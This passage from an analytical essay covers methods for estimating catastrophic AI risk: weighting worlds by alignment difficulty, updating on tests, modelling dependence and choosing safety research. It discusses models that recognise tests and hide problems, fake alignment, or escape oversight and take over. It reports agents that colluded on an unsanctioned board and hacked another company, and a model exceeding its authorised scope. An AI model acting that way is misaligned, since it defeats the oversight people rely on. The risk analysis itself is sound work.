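The people most affected were "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who combine many small ideas, when they specialised in the topic. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, largely dismissed the unfamiliar scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar resistance in judgments about the past, where experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone differently. The foxes' susceptibility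 is worrying for estimates of AI risk, because open-minded specialists are the people who can describe the worlds in most detail. But foxes forecast better than hedgehogs overall, so this is not a reason to stop considering unfamiliar worlds. It would probably help to write down rough weights before developing the stories and to ask for a reason if a weight later changes.

None of these experiments involved AI, and most of the questions had checkable answers. The experiments show which way people's judgments tend to go wrong, but not how large the errors are in any particular estimate of AI risk.

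### Updating on a test

An estimator can use Bayes' rule to update her initial weights, however she chose them. She multiplies each weight by the probability of the new evidence in that world, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Evidence that is equally likely in every world leaves the weights unchanged, even if it sounds reassuring.

Suppose that developers give a new model behavioural tests, which measure what it does but not how it works inside. The model passes with probability 0.9 in the easy world, 0.6 in the intermediate world and 0.8 in the hard world. The probability is higher in the hard world than in the intermediate one because systems in the hard world may recognise a test and behave well during it, or their problems may appear only later.

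| World type | Weight before | Chance of a pass | Weight after a pass | Weight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Mixture estimate | 17.0% | | 16.9% | 17.5% |

A pass moves a lot of probability out of the intermediate world, but some of it goes to the hard world, so the total risk hardly changes. A failure doesn't change the total risk much either, because it makes both the easy and hard worlds less likely.

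Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful systems. Revising the worlds' weights after a test makes this warning more exact. If the chance of a pass is 0.9 in the easy world and 0.8 in the hard world, a pass multiplies the ratio of the easy world's weight to the hard world's by 0.9/0.8. A ratio that starts at 2 therefore rises to 2.25. If the two worlds looked exactly alike, the multiplier would be 1, and no number of passes would help to tell them apart. Anthropic concludes that developers should act as though the pessimistic scenario may still be true until they have sufficient evidence that it isn't.

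The same pass can push people's estimates further apart. It lowers the estimate from 8.6% to 7.8% with the weights from the "mostly easy" row above, but raises it from 47.9% to 50.1% with those from the "mostly hard" row. This happens even though both estimators agree on how likely a pass is in each world. The pessimist gave little weight to the easy world to begin with, so most of the weight that the intermediate world loses goes to the hard one.

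A test that could detect concealed problems would be far more informative. If only 30% of models in the hard world passed it, and the other two figures stayed the same, a pass would lower the original estimate from 17.0% to 9.6% and a failure would raise it to 31.4%. That is one reason to develop methods for examining a system's internal processes, though these methods might also fail in a hard world.

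Repeating the behavioural test is not a reliable substitute. If the results were independent within each world, ten passes in a row would lower the risk to 8.8%. But a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Suppose that in the hard world 80% of systems recognise every test and so pass all ten, while in the easy world, where failures are occasional accidents, a system has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Ten passes would then raise the risk to 34.5%, because a perfect record would be more typical of a system that was hiding something. If each system in the other worlds also either passed all ten tests or failed all ten, ten passes would be no more informative than one, and the risk would stay at 16.9%.

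Evidence can also change the risk within a world by changing what people do. A failed test might alarm developers enough to halve the risk in the intermediate and hard worlds, and the estimate after a failure would then be 8.8% instead of 17.5%. An estimator therefore has to judge separately what the evidence shows about the kind of world and how people will react to it.

People also tend to revise their beliefs too little. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, foxes who were surprised by an event moved their beliefs about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs only 19%. After a failure on the more informative test, when the estimate should rise to 31.4%, a typical fox would raise it only to 25.5% and a typical hedgehog to 19.8%. With a mixture, people still have to judge how likely the evidence is in each world, but they can then calculate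 the new weights instead of judging those too.

A world given zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. It is sensible to leave a little weight on worlds that seem absurd, since people can be wrong even when they feel almost certain. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time.

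### What happened in 2025 and 2026

When *How difficult is AI Alignment?* came out in 2024, its examples of failures in ordinary use all belonged to levels 1 to 3. Failures at level 4 and above had appeared only in experiments designed to provoke them. It is no longer safe to assume that failures at these higher levels appear only in such experiments.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

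How far the attack should move the weights depends on which level it fits. Agents that pursue a high score by any available means resemble the automated research program that got around its computing limits, which the 2024 article put at levels 1 to 3. But the article also describes level 4 or 5 as a system that pursues reward whenever it can get away with it. The levels depend on which technique would have prevented the behaviour, and a single incident can't show whether more careful human feedback would have been enough. The attack gives little support to level 6, where a system hides a long-term goal and waits, because breaking into another company would probably attract attention.

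To illustrate the rough size of the update, suppose the chance of such an incident by now was 20% in easy worlds, 50% in intermediate ones and 40% in hard ones. The weights become 22%, 56% and 22%, and the estimate rises from 17.0% to 20.0%, mostly because the easy world now seems less likely. Someone who thinks careless testing could have caused the incident in any world would assign it more similar probabilities across the worlds and update less.

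In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This is further evidence against the easiest worlds, where a leading developer should be able to get a model to respect such limits easily. But the tests found the problem and the company held the model back, which is how people avoid harm in an intermediate world. So the decision is also a reason to slightly lower the estimated risk within worlds where failures are visible. It gives less reason to lower the risk within hard worlds, because dangerous models there would pass the tests.

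The two events aren't independent evidence, because both involve one company's models, which probably share training methods and weaknesses. If the estimator applied the same 20%, 50% and 40% a second time, the easy world's weight would fall again, from 22% to 11%. She should first estimate how likely the second event was in each world, given that the first had happened. Otherwise she would be treating the events as independent, which is the same mistake people make with premise chains.

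Some researchers at AI laboratories are more optimistic. Jan Leike's view that alignment increasingly looks solvable, even after the shift to reinforcement learning, is real evidence against worlds where every new problem is hard to correct. It is much weaker evidence against levels 8 to 10, where methods work for years on less capable systems before they fail. In 2025, Evan Hubinger similarly thought that current models were mostly quite well aligned, but he expected the hard part to come when systems became too capable for people to oversee.

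Both work at Anthropic, so they have seen more than outsiders have, but they also have reasons to hope their work is succeeding. An estimator who has already updated on published test results should give their opinions less additional weight, because they rest partly on the same results.

This evidence seems to justify moving some probability from the easy world to the intermediate one, because systems misbehave in serious ways without anyone asking them to, and so far people have been able to notice and respond. It is much less clear whether the hard world has become more or less likely, because many systems in that world would, at this stage, behave like those in the intermediate world.

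### The case against weights

Uncertain probabilities for the worlds may still be more useful than none. Climate researchers argued about a similar choice in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely, and its next assessment projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 degrees by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, argued in *What is “dangerous” climate change?* that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous part of such a range is, and that if experts refused to estimate it, people with less knowledge would make their own guesses.

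Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on population, technology and political choices, which nobody can measure in advance. They feared that expert guesses presented as probabilities would hide the uncertainty.

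Their distinction between physical quantities and emissions would also separate the two main kinds of AI world. Alignment difficulty is more like a physical quantity, because how a given design responds to given training doesn't depend on what governments decide. Political response is more like emissions. A government deciding whether to cooperate has little use for a forecast of its own decision, and a low probability might discourage it from trying. But an outsider can reasonably estimate what governments will do.

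The research on equal shares supports Schneider's point that people will supply their own weights. Readers who see three worlds without weights may well treat them as equally likely, which implies a risk of 25.0% in the running example. Nobody would have argued for that number, and it would change if the writer split one of the worlds in two.

One possible compromise is to use a range of weights. If the hard world's weight is between 10% and 40%, and the rest is split equally between the other two worlds, the total risk is between 11% and 29%. Readers can then see how much of the disagreement comes from that weight. But the range needs to be wide. Slovic and colleagues report that when people choose limits they are 98% sure contain the true value, the true value falls outside those limits between 20% and 50% of the time.

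## Estimating catastrophe within a world, and the dependence that remains

Once an estimator has weighted the worlds, she needs the risk of catastrophe in each one. She can estimate it directly, for example by supposing that alignment is moderately hard and asking how likely a catastrophe would then be. Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A and 75% for Plan E are direct estimates. Or she can write a short chain of premises for each world, like the three steps in the invented example.

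A forecaster can judge the probability of catastrophe directly, with one number per world. That number can allow for dependence between the steps to catastrophe if she considers how they interact, but readers can't check whether she did. If she says 10% and a colleague says 30%, neither can tell whether they disagree about how easily systems escape oversight or about how well people correct mistakes. A chain of probabilities, one for each step, would show where they disagree. But the later probabilities must be conditional on the earlier steps even within a single world, so she still has to account for dependence between steps, though on a smaller scale.

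Direct judgement has a related weakness because the "intermediate" category is broad, ranging from worlds where alignment is almost easy to worlds where it is almost unsolvable. Someone who pictures a typical case in the middle may get its risk right and still misjudge the average risk across the category.

### What fixing the world removes

The law of total covariance shows how much dependence a partition deals with. The covariance of two events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. According to the law, this equals the average covariance inside the worlds plus the covariance of the two events' probabilities across worlds:

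Cov(A, B) = Σ P(w) × Cov(A, B | w) + Cov(P(A | w), P(B | w))

The last term is the dependence that comes from not knowing which world we are in, and a mixture accounts for it automatically. The sum before it is the dependence that remains within worlds. An estimator who multiplies unconditional step probabilities inside each world assumes that this sum is zero, which may be false.

The three-world example did exactly this. Suppose now that the intermediate world consists of two equally likely kinds, one milder and one harsher.

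| World type | Weight | Misaligned systems are built | They escape oversight | Correction fails | Within-world risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Intermediate, milder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Intermediate, harsher | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 44.8% | 8.96% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 12.96% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | | | 22.08% |

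The intermediate world's risk has risen from 10% to 22.6%, although its average probabilities are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. This raises the total risk from 17.0% to 22.1%. For the first two steps, the covariance across the original three worlds was 0.067. The covariance inside the intermediate world is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, which adds 0.036 when multiplied by that world's weight of 0.4. The original three worlds therefore accounted for about two thirds of the dependence between these steps.

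The estimator could also have reached 22.6% without splitting the intermediate world, by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. If developers there have built misaligned systems, the world is probably one of the harsher kind, so the chance of an escape is 68% instead of 50%. If an escape has also happened, the chance that correction fails is about 66% instead of 40%. But this requires her to reason backwards from events to the kind of world she is in, which the mixture was supposed to let her avoid.

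Remaining dependence can also lower the risk. Suppose that in half of the intermediate worlds misaligned systems are rare and people watch them carelessly, while in the other half they are common and people watch them carefully. If the steps have probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in the careless half and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 in the careful half, the risk is 6.4% in each half, and the total falls to 15.6%.

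### When to stop splitting

Each split in this example requires three more step probabilities and one more weight. It also gives the estimator another chance to overweight the type of world she divided. If she kept splitting until the type of world determined the outcome, every within-world risk would be 0% or 100%, and choosing the weights would amount to answering the original question.

A split changes the estimate only if at least two of the steps differ between the parts. If milder and harsher intermediate worlds differed only in how often systems escape, the average risk would still be 10%. She therefore has little reason to divide a world unless she can think of some fact, such as how well AI systems hide their goals, that would change two or more steps in it.

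Another way to decide is to calculate how large an error ignoring the dependence could cause. *Discussion*, a chapter of a thesis on automating models of AI risk, suggests computing bounds on the result under different assumptions about correlation. In the example, the chance that all three steps happen in a given world can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, or lower than the sum of the three probabilities minus 2 (or zero, if that is negative).

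| World type | Risk if steps are independent | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk | Possible change in the total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2% | 0% | 10% | −0.1 to +3.9 |
| Intermediate | 10% | 0% | 40% | −4.0 to +12.0 |
| Hard | 64.8% | 60% | 80% | −1.0 to +3.0 |
| Total | 17.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% | −5.0 to +19.0 |

Without separate worlds, the average step probabilities only limit the risk to between 0% and 38%. Sorting into worlds by difficulty rules out the low estimates but almost none of the high ones. The extremes are unlikely because they require the steps to occur together as often, or as rarely, as their probabilities allow. Still, the table shows that the intermediate world should be divided first. In the hard world, every step is already likely, so even strong dependence between the steps changes the risk little.

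The thesis suggests other ways to handle leftover correlation. The estimator can add a hidden common cause, such as a research culture that affects both how fast capabilities advance and how much developers invest in safety. She can use a copula, a function that links several probabilities with a chosen strength of dependence and leaves each one unchanged. She can also build several models with different correlations and combine their results. With a copula, she doesn't have to describe new worlds, but she still has to choose how strong the dependence is, and she may have even less to base that choice on.

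### Four layers of safety

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, contains a published estimate that gives a more realistic case to test. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research needed to make it that powerful. If neither happens, the goals of powerful systems may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Any one of these is enough for survival, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

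The calculation is a premise chain of failures. It multiplies the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has, and continues in the same way through alignment and oversight. The middle four columns of the table below give the chance that each layer works if the previous ones have failed.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
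|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These views are illustrative and don't come from a survey. "Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but it excludes cases where AI systems merely hold political power. The results cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate, which runs only to 2070.

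Two of the paper's numerical statements need correcting. Cappelen and colleagues say that a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, should put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75⁴. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, but it is the pessimist who thinks destruction is likelier by that ratio. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

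They conclude from the calculations that the risk is significant, at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep the total risk below 5%, someone would then need to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. These calculations assume that the four layers cover every way to survive. The paper mentions other possibilities, such as misaligned systems held in a stable conflict with one another, which it treats as a special case of oversight. A separate fifth layer with a 20% chance of working after the others had failed would lower every figure in the last column by a fifth.

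### When the layers fail together

Cappelen and colleagues recognise that survival depends on whether the "holes" in each layer are independent of those in the others. In their introduction, they call the challenges to the four stories structurally independent, but they later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Strategic conflict between AI systems and people makes it harder both to give the systems safe goals and to control them. Fallible people and equipment also limit how reliable either layer can be.

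The formula allows for this overlap because each failure's probability is conditional on the earlier failures. But the overlap is easy to forget in the paper's analogy, which compares the layers to four coins, each with its own bias, and has humanity destroyed if all four land tails. Someone estimating AI risk doesn't know those biases, and a single fact, such as how hard alignment is, could bias several coins in the same direction.

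Suppose the moderate optimist gives alignment and oversight even chances because she can't tell which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In the easy world each fails 10% of the time, and in the hard world each fails 90% of the time. If alignment has failed, there is a 90% chance that the world is hard, so the chance that oversight fails too is 82%. Her estimate should therefore be 10.25% rather than 6.25%. If the plateaus' chance of failing stays at 25%, her estimate could be at most 12.5%, which it would reach if oversight always failed when alignment did.

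The same dependence weakens the 75% test. If two layers are independent and each has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, which just meets the test. In the example with two worlds, that chance is only 59%, so a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI leads to an 8.2% chance of destruction.

With more layers, the effect of dependence can be enormous. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a fairly small common cause removes most of the apparent safety. If each technique fails 5% of the time in nine tenths of worlds and 55% of the time in the rest, the average is still 10%, but all ten fail together about once in 4,000 cases.

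Dung and Mai then look for actual common causes of failure by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as systems learning early to fake good behaviour, or capabilities jumping suddenly. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, all take few resources to use and might fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if systems apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

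Some combinations look better, such as debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and modifies the internal patterns behind a system's behaviour. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation. But the table is exploratory and doesn't always match the text. It lists iterated amplification, where a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, while the discussion says the method may be prone to both. A mark in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques that share a mark may still usually fail in different cases.

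In a mixture, these conditions are more useful as world types than as a count of shared weaknesses. For example, the condition "systems learn early to fake good behaviour" doesn't mention catastrophe, but it would change the chance that several layers fail. An estimator splitting the intermediate world could start with conditions like this one.

Layers can also depend on each other in a way that makes joint failure less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster has occurred, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Had the technology failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. In that case, an early failure of oversight would make a cultural plateau more likely. The four-layer calculation cannot represent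 this because it includes the plateau only once, before oversight.

Dependence between years can lower the long-run risk of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks will accumulate, since oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. If the annual risk were 0.1% and independent from year to year, the chance of destruction within 1,000 years would be 63%. If the annual risk were instead 1% in a tenth of worlds and zero in the rest, the average risk in the first year would still be 0.1%, but the chance of destruction within 1,000 years would be only 10%. A single failure is enough to destroy a world, so concentrating failures in a few worlds lowers the overall chance of destruction. They note that their argument requires risks that aren't perfectly correlated. The example shows that it also depends on how likely it is that oversight can be made permanently reliable.

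### Drawing the dependence as a network

An estimator can also show the dependence explicitly, instead of splitting worlds further, by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to the ones it directly affects. Each factor has a table giving its probability for every combination of the factors that point to it. A mixture is a simple network in which the world type has an arrow to each step. If the steps still depend on each other within a world type, the network needs more arrows, perhaps from "systems escape oversight" to "correction fails". Two factors are independent in the network if no arrows lead from one to the other and they have no common cause, so leaving out an arrow is also a judgement.

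*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) attempts to model catastrophic AI risk so that takeoff and misalignment can share causes instead of appearing as separate premises. It builds on an earlier diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence and how capabilities might advance after that, including through sudden jumps and self-improvement. Another part covers whether machine learning will produce mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that pursue objectives of their own. The model then includes the effect of safety research on these questions, and ends with failure modes and takeover scenarios.

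The team planned to fill in the model with available data and experts' probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would then draw values at random many times to calculate how likely each outcome was. Before asking for numbers, the team wanted to know whether experts understood the terms in the same way, since averaging their dates for the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" makes little sense if they mean different things by it. It designed an exercise in which experts sort terms on cards into groups and explain their choices, but had tested this only internally when it described the plan.

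The 2022 report mapped the arguments and included initial software that could take probability estimates. A follow-up, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put numbers into a working model centered on Carlsmith's six premises rather than the whole map. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, and can decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's argument compared with broader considerations, such as what happened with earlier technologies.

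The follow-up also lets each probability vary over a range, to represent how much experts disagree. As the ranges widen, the median estimate based on Carlsmith's figures falls from 5% to about 0.75%. The article notes that this doesn't make the world safer. The relevant quantity is the mean, which hardly changes because the model draws the six values independently, so their covariances are zero. The article states that this leaves out the true covariances, which are probably not zero. The fall in the median and the stable mean both depend on assuming independence. If all six values moved up and down together, the median would stay at 5% however wide the ranges became, and the mean would rise.

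The reviewers' answers suggest that this matters. The median of their implied estimates was 9.15%, but when the model drew the six answers separately from distributions fitted to the reviewers' answers, the median was under 1%. The separate draws probably explain part of the gap. The article suggests replacing the yes-or-no question of whether misaligned AI is developed with a distribution over alignment difficulty, where the chance of success varies with the difficulty. That would make part of the model a mixture.

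Such networks take a lot of work to fill in. The same thesis says in its *Preface* that the MTAIR team showed formal modelling of AI risk arguments was possible, "even if arduously manual". A factor that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points to a similar problem with correlations between parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten form 45. The paper reports that most current models assume independence, which it calls "rarely justified".

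*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how much work even a single scenario takes. Experts estimate every parameter of the model at several levels of AI capability, giving a best guess and a confidence interval for each. They follow a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. The same experts work through the whole model, because making some estimates first helps them with many of the others. This should help them notice dependence, but mistakes the group shares can affect every estimate.

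Jackson and colleagues note that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so representing feedback requires an extension of the method. For example, an AI failure might lead to new laws, which slow AI development and change the chance of further failures. They also say that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to compare them with. Most of the factors in a model of AI takeover lack such data. A small partition with one or two extra arrows will probably be more useful than a large network whose tables nobody can fill in with confidence.

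### Whether breaking up the question helps

This effort is worthwhile only if people estimate parts better than wholes. Cappelen and colleagues, like many others, argue that dividing a large question into smaller ones is a productive way to estimate a probability. They offer an argument for this rather than a test, and nobody can check which method gives more accurate probabilities of AI catastrophe.

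The gap between the superforecasters' direct and step-by-step answers about Carlsmith's premises doesn't show which answers were better. Tetlock's scenario exercises, which made experts' forecasts less accurate, are closer to a test because those forecasts could be checked against what happened. But the experts were describing more possible outcomes. Dividing worlds by alignment difficulty means describing background conditions instead, which may not reduce accuracy in the same way.

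*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Twenty-two organisations had argued for decades about what to do with them. After a model set out the assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the organisations agreed on the same plan. This is evidence that explicit models can help people settle a dispute, which may be their main value for AI as well. It is little evidence that the probabilities in them are accurate.

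Decomposition should help more when the errors in the separate steps are independent. Suppose an estimator's probability for each of three steps is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 3.4. A direct judgement that is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5 would be less accurate than the product in the first case and more accurate in the second. Someone who tends towards optimism or pessimism may therefore gain little from breaking up the question.

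The article suggests that people worried about long chains use only three steps, covering when AI arrives, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI takes over. Within a world, the difficulty of alignment is already fixed, so only one or two steps might remain. Estimators can also judge the probability of catastrophe directly, which adds just one number. If a chain gives 10% for the intermediate world and the direct judgement is 25%, the gap needs an explanation, and a hidden split like the one above is a good candidate.

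### How bad the catastrophe is

A mixture estimate treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but the term covers very different events. Under California's SB 53, according to Jackson and colleagues, a catastrophic risk can be one that contributes to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone who wants to know the expected loss, and not just the probability, has to add a third factor:

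Expected loss = Σ P(w) × P(C | w) × L(w)

Here L(w) is the average loss if a catastrophe happens in world w. Suppose this loss, as a share of everything humanity stands to lose, is 20% in the easy world, 50% in the intermediate one and 90% in the hard one. With the original within-world risks, the expected loss is 13.7%.

In the example, catastrophes are both more likely and worse in the hard world. More than three quarters of them happen there, so the average severity of those that occur is 80%. A common mistake is to average the severities using the worlds' weights, which gives 46%, and then multiply by the total risk of 17.0%. The result, 7.8%, is too low because it ignores the link between likelihood and severity.

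Catastrophes aren't necessarily more severe when alignment is harder. If alignment is hard, an AI that takes over may have goals further from what people want. But if alignment is easy, a small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power and keep it. In an estimate that includes misuse, L could be large in easy worlds even if AI takeover is rare there.

A single number for each world also leaves out how much severity could vary. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts in 37 countries gave a probability distribution for the severity of each risk over five years under two scenarios. In one scenario, organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A distribution is more useful than a typical value when a few extreme cases account for most of the harm. If 99% of catastrophes killed 1,000 people and 1% killed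 a billion, the typical death toll would be 1,000, but the average would be about ten million.

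## What the method is used to decide

Organisations that divide the future into kinds of world mostly do so to choose what to work on. They don't need a total risk for that. A laboratory deciding between two research projects needs to know how much risk each would remove, and it can ignore any risk that neither project affects. People who use the method rarely publish a total. Published totals tend to be one person's overall judgement. For example, a top researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

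### Anthropic's portfolio

In Anthropic's three scenarios, alignment is nearly solved already, solvable with a large effort, or unsolvable. Anthropic drew them up to explain what it calls a portfolio approach. It did not want to bet on one scenario, so it looked for a research programme that would be useful in all of them.

In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic expects its work to matter less, because catastrophic safety failures are unlikely whatever it does. Its alignment research would mainly deliver the benefits of AI sooner and reduce near-term harms, and the company might shift its efforts towards helping policymakers with problems such as changes in the balance of power.

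In the intermediate scenario, Anthropic would identify the risks and spread safe training methods. If alignment turned out to be moderately easy, it would expect to make progress by refining Constitutional AI. If alignment were harder, its most promising approach would be mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that no safety technique can prevent a catastrophe, and warn governments and other institutions so they could stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

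Anthropic thinks safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect in the intermediate scenario. The research has little to prevent in the optimistic scenario and is unlikely to change the risk much in the pessimistic one. This comparison does not account for how likely each scenario is.

Anthropic published no weights. On the forum LessWrong, an employee declined to give an official distribution but said that the staff's views averaged close to equal weights, with little evidence either way. People also tend to choose equal weights when they have little evidence, so the average is better evidence of the staff's uncertainty than of which type of world is likely.

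### What an action is worth

The value of an action is the risk it removes, added up over the worlds:

Value = Σ P(w) × [P(C | w) − P(C | w, action)]

The term in brackets is the fall in risk within a world, which is negative if the action makes that world more dangerous. The formula assumes that the action does not change the weights, which is reasonable for a research project when the worlds differ in alignment difficulty.

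In the running example, the easy, intermediate and hard worlds have weights of 40%, 40% and 20% and risks of 0.2%, 10% and 64.8%. The hard world accounts for 76% of the total risk. Halving the risk in the intermediate world lowers the total by 2.0 percentage points (0.4 × 5), while cutting the risk in the hard world by a quarter lowers it by 3.2 points (0.2 × 16.2). Eliminating all the risk in the easy world would lower it by less than a tenth of a point.

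A project aimed at the hard world may also be less likely to work, which could reconcile this result with Anthropic's emphasis on the intermediate world. If the intermediate project has an 80% chance of success and the hard one 40%, their expected values are 1.6 and 1.3 points, so the intermediate project is better. The hard project is better only if it is at least 62% as likely to succeed as the intermediate one. Cost can also reverse the order. If both projects were certain to work but the hard one cost twice as much, it would remove 1.6 points for the same money the intermediate project needs to remove 2.0.

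Diminishing returns are a better reason than uncertainty about the world to spread a budget across projects. If each extra pound spent on a project reduced risk by the same amount, the whole budget should go to the project with the largest reduction per pound, however unsure the estimator was. But returns usually diminish. Once a developer has halved the risk in the intermediate world, halving it again removes only one more point, and the hard world may then be the better place to spend.

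An action can also be useful without being aimed at any one world. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a rough playbook for an imaginary developer called Magma, focuses on strategies that apply across as many scenarios as possible. In the running example, an action that cut the risk by a fifth in every world would lower the overall risk by 3.4 points, slightly more than either specialised project would.

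One of Anthropic's top priorities is to find out which scenario is real. Suppose a developer can carry out only one of the two specialised projects and is certain that whichever she chooses will succeed. Without further information, she chooses the hard one and removes 3.2 points of risk. If she knew the world in advance, she would choose the project that suited it and remove 5.2 points on average, so perfect knowledge is worth 2.0 points.

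Real tests are worth much less. Most models in the hard world pass the behavioural test from the discussion of weights, and after a pass she would still choose the hard project. After a failure she would switch to the intermediate project, but it would be only slightly better, and overall the test adds 0.15 points. The version that only 30% of models in the hard world pass adds 0.23. That version changes her estimate of the total risk a great deal, but it seldom improves her choice by much.

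### When the same work helps in one world and harms in another

Anthropic trains some of the most powerful models partly for safety research. It believes the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Critics on LessWrong objected that training such models makes sense if alignment is easy, but is very dangerous if harmful abilities can appear abruptly in the next model. One of them wanted Anthropic to stop building larger models until it could explain how new abilities emerged in its existing ones.

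Suppose that training a more powerful model lowers the risk in the intermediate world from 10% to 6%, because researchers learn from it, but raises the risk in the hard world from 64.8% to 70.8%. With the running example's weights, the change in the intermediate world takes 1.6 percentage points off the total risk and the change in the hard world adds 1.2, so the total falls slightly. With equal weights, the same changes take off 1.3 points and add 2.0, so the total rises. Training the model lowers the total risk only if the intermediate world is more than one and a half times as likely as the hard one.

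These numbers are invented, but they show that the same plan can be good or bad depending on weights Anthropic hasn't published. The critic's sharper complaint was that this gives the company too much room to defend its plan. It can answer the worry about hard worlds by pointing to easier ones, where building larger models does little harm, or by saying that in a hard world larger models would supply the evidence for sounding the alarm. If Anthropic published even rough weights, outsiders could check whether these answers are consistent.

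The best reply is that work on simple techniques is needed in pessimistic scenarios too. In many of those scenarios, the techniques appear to work and then fail, and nobody can study that failure without models trained using them. Anthropic also argues that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working only on systems far behind the most advanced ones.

This argument is convincing as a defence of research on existing models but less so as a reason to build stronger ones, because the evidence has to come before the danger, and Anthropic warns that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. The company would also have to say beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

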